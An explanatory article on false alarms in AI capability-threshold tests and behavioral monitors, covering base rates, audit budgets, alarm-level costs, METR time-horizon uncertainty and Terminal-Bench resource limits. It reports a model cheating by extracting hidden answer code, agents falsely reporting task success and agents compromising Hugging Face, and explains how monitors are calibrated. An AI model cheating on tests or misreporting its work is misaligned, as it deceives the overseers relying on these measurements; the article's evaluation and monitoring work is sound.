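# False Positives in Dangerous-Capability Thresholds and AI Behavioral Monitors

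## What counts as a false positive, and why rare dangers produce many

Developers of advanced AI models use two kinds of alarm to find out whether a model is dangerous. A capability test checks, before release and often during training, whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computers. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads the work of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line) and flags anything suspicious. An alarm of either kind that goes off when nothing is wrong is a false positive. It can delay a release, stop an agent in the middle of legitimate work, or make someone spend an hour reading a harmless log.

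Capability tests have consequences because of safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie a model's level of ability to the safeguards they will require. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023 and reached version 3.3 in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compares twelve such policies. Most of them describe dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and developers compare test results with these thresholds to decide whether a model has crossed one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not anyone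 plans to release it.

A spurious crossing is a test result above a capability threshold from a model whose real ability lies below it. This definition only works if the threshold is clear enough to compare an ability with, and often the threshold is a phrase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and deploy them. The same review gave Anthropic 25% for stating its thresholds in numbers, though Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. With wording like that, two experts can look at the same results and disagree about whether there was an error. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, therefore want experts to argue about a threshold while they design the test,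 so that they can agree on the verdict when the results come in. In their example, a model crosses the threshold if it can write code that spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time.

At least on paper, monitors have the simpler task of deciding whether a transcript, the record of one agent's run, is harmful. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the monitor gives each step it judges a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raises a flag as soon as a score reaches a chosen alarm level. A lower level catches more harm but also flags more harmless work. The false positive rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per message or per transcript. Harmless transcripts in one part of the benchmark average about 28 messages. If a monitor scored every message, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each, about a quarter of those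 transcripts would get at least one flag. All the rates below are per transcript.

### Four outcomes and a base rate

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 10 are bad, and flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Each transcript has one of four outcomes.

| | Bad transcript | Harmless transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (true positives) | about 10,000 (false positives) |
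| Not flagged | 1 (false negative, or miss) | about 989,990 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, uses the terms "false alarm rate" and "miss rate", which is one minus recall. Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the table, so neither depends on how many bad transcripts there are.

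Precision does. It is the share of flags that are correct, and it runs along the top row: 9 out of about 10,009, or 0.09%. For each real catch, someone reads roughly 1,100 harmless transcripts. With π for the base rate (how common bad cases are among everything examined), r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The odds form is easier to remember. A flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by r/f, which is 90 in this case. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds started at about one in 100,000, so after a flag they are still only about one in 1,100. The monitor is also right 99% of the time overall, and a vendor would advertise that figure.

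Improving recall to 100%, so that the monitor caught all ten bad transcripts, would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%. For half the flags to be correct with recall still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, around a thousandth of its original value.

*HALLMARK* (2026) measured a similar problem in AI tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, so about 24 in 25 are false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fabrications, but their precision, the share of flags that are correct, was below 3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fabrications than GPT-5.1 but had a precision of 9.3%, because it flagged far fewer sound references. These figures imply that a flag from GPT-5.1 multiplied the odds that a reference was fabricated by about two,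 and a flag from Gemini by about five, compared with 90 in the example above. These models are no longer the newest, and a better tool would score higher, but the ranking of tools by precision is the same at any base rate.

Test sets obscure the problem because their builders include many bad cases to study. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to anticipate harmful conduct, corrects for this by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It sets a bar it describes as lenient, a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and found that no model it tested struck the balance needed for real use. Even 8% is high for a rare danger. At that base rate, a monitor with 75% recall and a 2.8% false-positive rate reaches about 70% precision. If only ten cases in a million are bad, about one in 3,700 of the same monitor's flags is correct.

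### What people can read

Somebody has to read the flags, and that puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate before anyone asks what precision would be nice to have. Let N be the number of cases, D the number of bad ones and B the number that people can review, the audit budget. If they must read every flag, then true and false flags together cannot exceed B:

rD + f(N − D) ≤ B, so f ≤ (B − rD) / (N − D)

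When the number of bad cases is much smaller than both B and N, the right-hand side is about B/N. Fifty reviews per million transcripts therefore allow a false-positive rate of at most 0.005%. (Anthropic's staff read about fifty transcripts a week when monitoring the company's own agents.) The false-positive rate of the monitor in the example is two hundred times this limit.

Raising the alarm level until only fifty transcripts are flagged is better than leaving it alone and reading fifty of the 10,009 flags at random. A random fifty has about a 4% chance of including at least one bad transcript. The monitor and readers together would then catch, on average, less than 0.5% of the bad transcripts, even though the monitor alone has a recall of 90%. In the best case, a monitor with the higher alarm level would still catch nine of the ten bad transcripts, so the fifty flags would include nine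 real ones and precision would be 18%. Real monitors lose some recall as the alarm level rises, and the size of the loss depends on how far apart the scores of bad and harmless transcripts are.

For some monitors, no alarm level is high enough to make false positives rare. Pramod and colleagues point out that any alarm level that flags anything has a false-positive rate at least as high as the share of harmless transcripts that get the maximum score. One monitor they built gave that score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts in one test, so it could not meet even their 10% limit on the false-positive rate.

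That 10% budget is also far above the rates in the earlier arithmetic. On a million transcripts, it means 100,000 false flags. An earlier study by Greenblatt and others, which Pramod and colleagues take as a model, let reviewers see 2% of runs, or 20,000 per million. A monitor that does well at either budget may still do poorly at 0.005%, and a small benchmark cannot show whether it does. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester needs about 60,000 harmless cases without one false flag to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.005%. The decomposition part of the benchmark, in which users split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, has 583 harmless cases.

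Greenblatt's study belongs to AI control, research on how to use a capable model safely even if it might be working against its developers. A common tool in this field is the trusted monitor, a weaker model that developers consider safe enough to watch a stronger one they trust less. The monitor often misjudges work that is too complex for it, and the scores of bad and harmless runs overlap. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It therefore needs no examples of the danger, but it will also flag a new employee with unusual habits.

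Operators of either tool have plenty of normal activity to calibrate on and few if any real attacks. The natural procedure is therefore to run the monitor over harmless transcripts, sort the scores, and set the alarm level so that the share above it is small enough to review. Pramod and colleagues set their levels this way, which fixes the false-positive rate no matter how rare misuse is. They observe that in practice the level is determined by review capacity rather than a precision target. Operators of an anomaly detector have little other choice, because nobody knows its recall against an attack that nobody has seen.

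The same approach works fairly well when bad cases are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on a task they have failed. When reviewers read the 10% of runs that a simple statistical detector ranked as most suspicious, they found 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they read were false successes. With the same share of reviews, the strongest AI judge found 13%. The detector's results imply that around 7% of all runs were false successes, several thousand times the base rate in the worked example.

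Machines can do part of the reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass what they flag to slower automated investigators that need more. The system pages staff only when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. B/N then limits only the flags that reach people, so the earlier stages can flag far more readily. OpenAI puts the overhead of these stages at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run.

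### Error and precaution

Low base rates are much less of a problem for capability thresholds than for behavioral monitors, because developers test few models and a fair share of them may be near the threshold. If one model in ten has crossed it, and a test has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, about two thirds of the test's alarms are correct. False positives still matter because each alarm has serious consequences and developers run many tests. If a model below the threshold takes ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

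Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing in which false positives cannot occur. They estimate how dangerous a system is by the most severe test it passes, and they assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. This simplification is sensible for their purpose, which was to study late warnings. In practice, a system can pass a test above its true level by luck, by memorizing the answers, or because the grader is faulty. A rule that takes the highest result will then select these mistaken passes.

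A precautionary determination differs from a mistaken result. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) did not assert that Astra had reached the threshold, but the company still tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. That finding, and a security incident in which other OpenAI agents had compromised the AI company Hugging Face, also led OpenAI to slow the scaling of its models, with a two-week pause in one kind of training. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold.

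The company's concern about the danger turned out to be correct. Had the later tests gone the other way, the August statement would still have been true, because the company could not rule out a threshold crossing on the evidence it had, and the pause might still have been worthwhile. It is fair to judge a precaution by what the decision-makers knew and how much each possible mistake would have harmed them. The same test applies to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stronger biological safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

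When one of OpenAI's highest-priority monitoring alerts goes off, OpenAI expects the on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. Some of the activities they pause will be harmless. Pausing may still have been good policy in those cases, even though the flag was an error.

Whether an alarm is a false positive also depends on what it is meant to indicate. In a 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind set an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests, meant to trip before a model reaches the critical level. A model that trips the alert while still some way below that level has not produced a false positive, because the alert is meant to indicate that the model is near the critical level, not that it has reached it.

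Precaution can become a habit, though, and "cannot rule out" gets easier to say with every stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold, so less depends on an uncertain judgment. But a developer that acts on doubt and never goes back to test, as OpenAI did with Astra, will not learn how often its precautions were needed.

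### Choosing the alarm level

How much doubt should trigger an alarm depends on the costs of the two errors. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, A the cost of a false alarm and p the probability that the danger is real. Staying silent costs pM on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − p)A. The alarm is worth raising when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, raising an alarm is justified whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. Most alarms raised near that level will be false, but the policy still does the least expected harm, which is the argument for precautionary determinations.

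*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through a small commercial example, a monitor that checks an AI system's draft replies to customers for confused names. An error that reaches the customer costs $50, and having a senior employee read a correct draft costs $0.42. Reading a draft therefore saves money on average if its chance of containing an error is above 0.83%, or about one in 120. Since 2% of the drafts contain an error, reading all of them would cost about $0.41 per draft, compared with $1.00 per draft for reading none. The best monitor setting the researchers found saved 99.1% of the cost of having no monitor. When 20% of drafts contained errors, the best setting added a second detector, which caught more errors but also raised more false flags. The researchers do not expect their dollar figures to hold elsewhere, and nobody has comparable figures for sabotage by an AI agent.

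For a monitor, the rule means lowering the alarm level as long as each extra true flag brings fewer than M/A extra false ones. The monitor in the worked example averages about 1,100 false flags per catch. If reading a flag costs $20, its flags are worth reading on average when a miss costs more than about $22,000, which serious sabotage surely would. A monitor with a precision of 0.09% can therefore still be useful, and the problem may be a shortage of people to read its flags. Until more readers are available, the audit budget determines the alarm level, and the cost rule only shows how much harm the shortage does.

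Many researchers take M to be enormous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies of whether AI helps people do harm should invert the usual priorities of behavioral science, because missing a model that enables an attacker to cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry anyone, and for lenient corrections when a study tests many hypotheses at once, since strict ones can hide real risks. They keep the conventional 5% false-positive rate for each test. Since behavioral studies commonly accept an 80% chance of detection, the proposal in practice makes the two error rates equal, which is milder than inverting them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also favors caution, but for a different reason. It argues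 that testers may not have found the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, so decision makers should treat test results as lower bounds and keep a safety margin.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. Gekker and colleagues add that an overly strict test may deprive the public of some of a model's benefits and leave people distrustful of the test when a risk does emerge. False alarms can also hinder safety work. OpenAI told users that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity.

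The cost rule can also account for false alarms that lead people to ignore later, real ones. If every false alarm adds a small probability δ of this happening, then A equals the direct loss from the false alarm plus δM. As M grows, the break-even probability levels off at about δ instead of falling toward zero. Someone who thinks a false alarm has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a later miss should not raise alarms at odds of one in a thousand, even over a catastrophe. Clymer and Gekker and their colleagues name this loss of trust as a risk but do not measure it, and those who would accept many false alarms have not shown that it is small. It may well differ between the two kinds of alarm, since a monitor can wear out its readers with thousands of false flags in a week, while a company makes only a handful of threshold decisions a year, all in public.

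## Sampling error near a threshold: METR's time-horizon estimates

Each of those few decisions depends on a limited number of test tasks, and a model can score higher on one set of tasks than its real ability warrants. METR's time-horizon estimates show how large this error can be. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

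The time horizon informs judgments about capability thresholds, but it is not a legal limit or a company's threshold. In late 2025, for instance, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because of the new model's time horizon and partly because METR saw no risky changes in its architecture or training incentives.

### From timed work to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful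 times, an average that gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable times for them.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six), and METR converted the scores to passes and failures. Success falls roughly in line with the logarithm of task length, so METR fits an S-shaped curve:

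p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the slope. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the slope. The 80% horizon does depend on the slope and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope near 0.6, which puts its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes.

Because the slope is so gentle, a small error in the pass rate causes a large error in the estimated horizon. If a lucky set of tasks made Opus 4.6 pass 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its estimated horizon would rise from 12 hours to almost 24.

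METR gets its intervals by resampling. It draws families of similar tasks at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks narrow the uncertainty in a time-horizon estimate less than their number suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always passed about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long and always failed about another third. Another attempt at a task with such consistent results would add almost no information.

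### Too few long tasks

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. A few months later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The top of the interval was less than five times the bottom for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6.

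The intervals grew because the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, kept the method and enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but none takes longer than 30 hours. Within weeks, a progress report by METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models already passed most of it.

A task is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts at 82 tasks of under four minutes, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that these results provide almost no information about its limits. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving during 2025, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The newer suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least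 once, leaving very few to show where its ability ended. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

With so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks can shift the estimate substantially. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data to count Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now had more passes, because a few failures on trivial tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. METR had also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

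*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the expanded task suite behind METR's latest estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The added tasks are much longer, which reduces one source of error, but most of the human times are now estimates, which adds another.

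### Whose time, and which tasks

Those human times were already uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

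Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. A task that many professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a set of METR's own software issues.

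METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time-horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. When it excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five machine-learning research tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

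The intervals account for sampling different tasks of a similar kind, but not for a different kind of work. Faisal describes a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's data on real tasks at the two companies to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Adding more tasks of the kind METR already uses would not close this gap.

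A tenfold increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A threshold set between 2 and 30 minutes would be especially prone to spurious crossings, because a tiny error in measured ability would produce a large error in the estimated horizon.

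### When the model cheats

How METR counts cheating can matter more than any of this. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026, it detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

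METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400, or more than five years of full-time work.

If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended entirely on how cheating was counted. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it may not have used, which can produce a false crossing. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have done the work honestly, which might hide a real crossing. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's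 Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

### The arithmetic of a near miss

Suppose a developer sets an alarm at a 16-hour horizon. It gives a model 40 independent tasks of 16 hours each, one attempt per task, and sounds the alarm if the model passes at least half. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a true horizon of about 11.5 hours passes 45% of such tasks on average. It should not set off the alarm, but the chance that it does is

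P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(40−k), summed from k = 20 to 40, ≈ 32%

The model passes 18 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so it needs only a little luck to pass 20.

Now suppose the developer runs five such tests, each on a different ability, and any one can trigger the alarm. If the model's true pass rate is 45% on each and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.32)^5, or about 85%.

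Real tests are rarely independent. Those that share agent software, a computing setup or a grader tend to err together. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the figure for five tests would be 32%, the same as for one. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of tests, it would be about 65%.

Checking successive versions of a model raises the same problem. If ten versions all have a true pass rate of 45%, and the developer uses fresh tasks for each, the chance of at least one spurious crossing is 98%. Reusing the tasks lowers this figure because the versions then share some of the same sampling error. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizon are highly correlated between models, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every estimate. They therefore trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon. The shared error largely cancels when METR compares two models,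 but not when a developer compares one model with a fixed line. A false alarm caused by easy tasks will therefore probably recur when the developer tests the next version on the same tasks.

In practice, successive versions also improve, so a spurious crossing is often followed by a real one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a task suite that overstates them by a factor of two makes the threshold appear crossed 3.6 months early. At that rate, successors to the 11.5-hour model in the example would reach 16 hours in less than two months.

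### What the remedies cost

The table shows how several rules would treat a model with a true pass rate of 45%, just below the threshold, and one with a true pass rate of 60%, well above it. All the figures assume independent tasks.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Spurious crossing (true rate 45%) | Missed crossing (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, at least 20 passes | 32% | 7% |
| 40 tasks, lower bound above the line (26 passes) | 1% | 68% |
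| 40 tasks, lower bound corrected for five tests (28 passes) | 0.1% | 87% |
| 290 tasks, at least 145 passes | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 290 tasks, lower bound above the line (160 passes) | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 290 tasks, lower bound corrected for five tests (166 passes) | under 0.1% | 15% |

Adding tasks is the only remedy here that reduces both errors, but it takes a lot of human labor. One timed human attempt at each of 290 sixteen-hour tasks would take 4,640 hours, almost twice the human time that went into METR's original suite. Many of those attempts would fail, as about half did on METR's longer tasks. The models would also keep improving while people built the test.

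If a developer requires the lower bound to clear the threshold, it raises the alarm only when a model exactly at the threshold would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well. With 40 tasks, this rule nearly eliminates spurious crossings, but it misses about two thirds of models with a true pass rate of 60%. Waiting for the lower bound also delays the alarm. The lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was less than half the central estimate. If intervals stayed that wide and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a developer using this rule would typically raise the alarm about four months late.

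Clustered standard errors account for correlation between similar tasks. A model that passes one of five similar database tasks is more likely to pass the other four, so the five provide less information than five unrelated tasks. With m tasks in each family and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tasks were independent. Forty tasks in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, therefore provide about as much information as 13 independent tasks. METR resamples by family for the same reason. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families.

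Clustering matters most for models well below the threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 30% passes at least half of 40 independent tasks less than 1% of the time, but about 7% of the time when the tasks are clustered. Using clustered standard errors doesn't change the score, so it reduces false alarms only if the alarm depends on the interval. Under the lower-bound rule, a developer would then need about 29 passes instead of 26 to raise the alarm, and would miss a model with a true pass rate of 60% about four times in five.

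The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of five tests gets 1% instead of 5%. On a 40-task test with a true rate of 60%, this raises the share of missed crossings from 68% to 87%. Simes's method is less strict. It triggers the alarm if the strongest result meets the 1% standard, or the two strongest both meet 2%, and so on, so several moderately strong results can trigger it together.

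Vaccaro and colleagues favor lenient corrections, citing Bonferroni's as too strict, and ask researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results. Their case for leniency is persuasive for models near the threshold, where a false alarm usually means acting a month or two early and a miss may mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. It is weaker when a model is far below the threshold but its estimate crosses because of clustered tasks or miscounted cheating, since the developer may keep unnecessary safeguards for a long time.

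What the developer sets out to prove also affects which error a correction prevents. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the model has reached the limit and require evidence that it has not, which is the statistical form of "cannot rule out". With 40 tasks and a limit of 50%, the developer would clear a model only if it passed 14 or fewer. A model with a true pass rate of 45% would fail to get clearance 87% of the time, and correcting for five tests would raise this to 96%. Because a strict correction in this setup protects the public while causing more false alarms, the case for leniency no longer applies.

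Their method also lets a developer check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without raising the error rate. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. They found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had used too few trials to support the claim. The shortage is worse for rare behavior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified if it must answer 299 prompts without harm. But even 520 clean prompts reduce the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%.

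In November 2026, the choice of rule mattered for one of Anthropic's thresholds. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy treats AI as having dramatically accelerated progress when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. A rule based on the central estimate would be about as likely to trigger as not, while one based on the lower bound would not trigger until the estimate reached about three times, if the interval stayed proportionally as wide. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already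 crossed the threshold, while the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

More data of the same kind might not settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it.

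## Changes in test setup: computing limits, tools and attempts in Terminal-Bench

METR's intervals do not show how results change when testers keep the same tasks but vary conditions such as the time limit, the available tools or the number of attempts. Terminal-Bench, a common test of AI agents, is useful here because several teams have run its tasks on the same models under different limits.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes them as whole jobs, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam. The agent gets written instructions and a container (a sealed-off software environment) with limits on processors, memory and time. A program called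 the harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. When the agent stops, a test program checks the result. Each task also comes with a known correct solution.

### Removing the limits

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran 13 commercial models on the benchmark with and without its memory and time limits. The tasks and harness stayed the same, and each model attempted every task five times in each condition. The table gives the share of attempts that passed for five of the models, with 95% intervals.

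| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% ± 4.5 | 74.6% ± 4.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% ± 4.1 | 83.1% ± 3.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% ± 4.0 | 79.1% ± 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% ± 4.2 | 76.0% ± 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% ± 4.6 | 43.4% ± 4.6 | 1.8 |

The gain for Opus 4.6 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Haiku's gain could easily be luck. But all 13 models scored higher without limits, by 5.6 points on average. If the limits made no difference, the chance of all 13 scoring higher would be about one in 8,000. If a developer had set an alarm at 80%, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it without any change to the model.

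Time seems to account for much of this. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts ended because the agent ran out of time, though the share ranged from 18% in Google's harness to 68% in Anthropic's. They then gave agents up to 32 times as long. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the basic harness that comes with the benchmark. With the longer limit, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, which looked like greater ability under the normal limit. Even with more time, the smallest models in the experiment leveled off with many tasks still unsolved.

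### Preventing crashes or making the task easier

Some failures under tight limits are no evidence of what the model can do. If a container allows only as much memory as a correct solution usually needs, a brief spike in memory use can kill the program. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the Chinese AI company Z.ai stopped one task's parallel jobs from exhausting the memory and installed a system package whose absence had crashed the agent. Together with similar fixes, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The fixes made nothing easier for an agent that was already running properly, so the higher score is more accurate.

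To distinguish such repairs from extra help, Buchanan and colleagues set a "feasibility floor", the point at which the known solution and the test program both run reliably. When a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the solution and test program needed. According to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for version 2.1, eight tasks had at least one valid approach that could not finish consistently within the original resources.

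Above the floor, extra resources can start to replace skill. In one task, the agent must crack the password of an encrypted archive. After Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time and memory, the pass rate rose from 75.0% to 86.7%. Some of the additional passes may come from agents that no longer crashed and some from agents that could search through more passwords, but the pass rate alone can't distinguish between them.

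The floor also depends on the one solution that the task's author wrote, and an agent with a slower but valid method may need more. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team therefore borrowed a method from an Anthropic study of how infrastructure affects coding scores. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. This makes the benchmark a better test of what a model can do eventually, but a worse test of dangers that depend on speed, such as an attack that defenders would notice within an hour.

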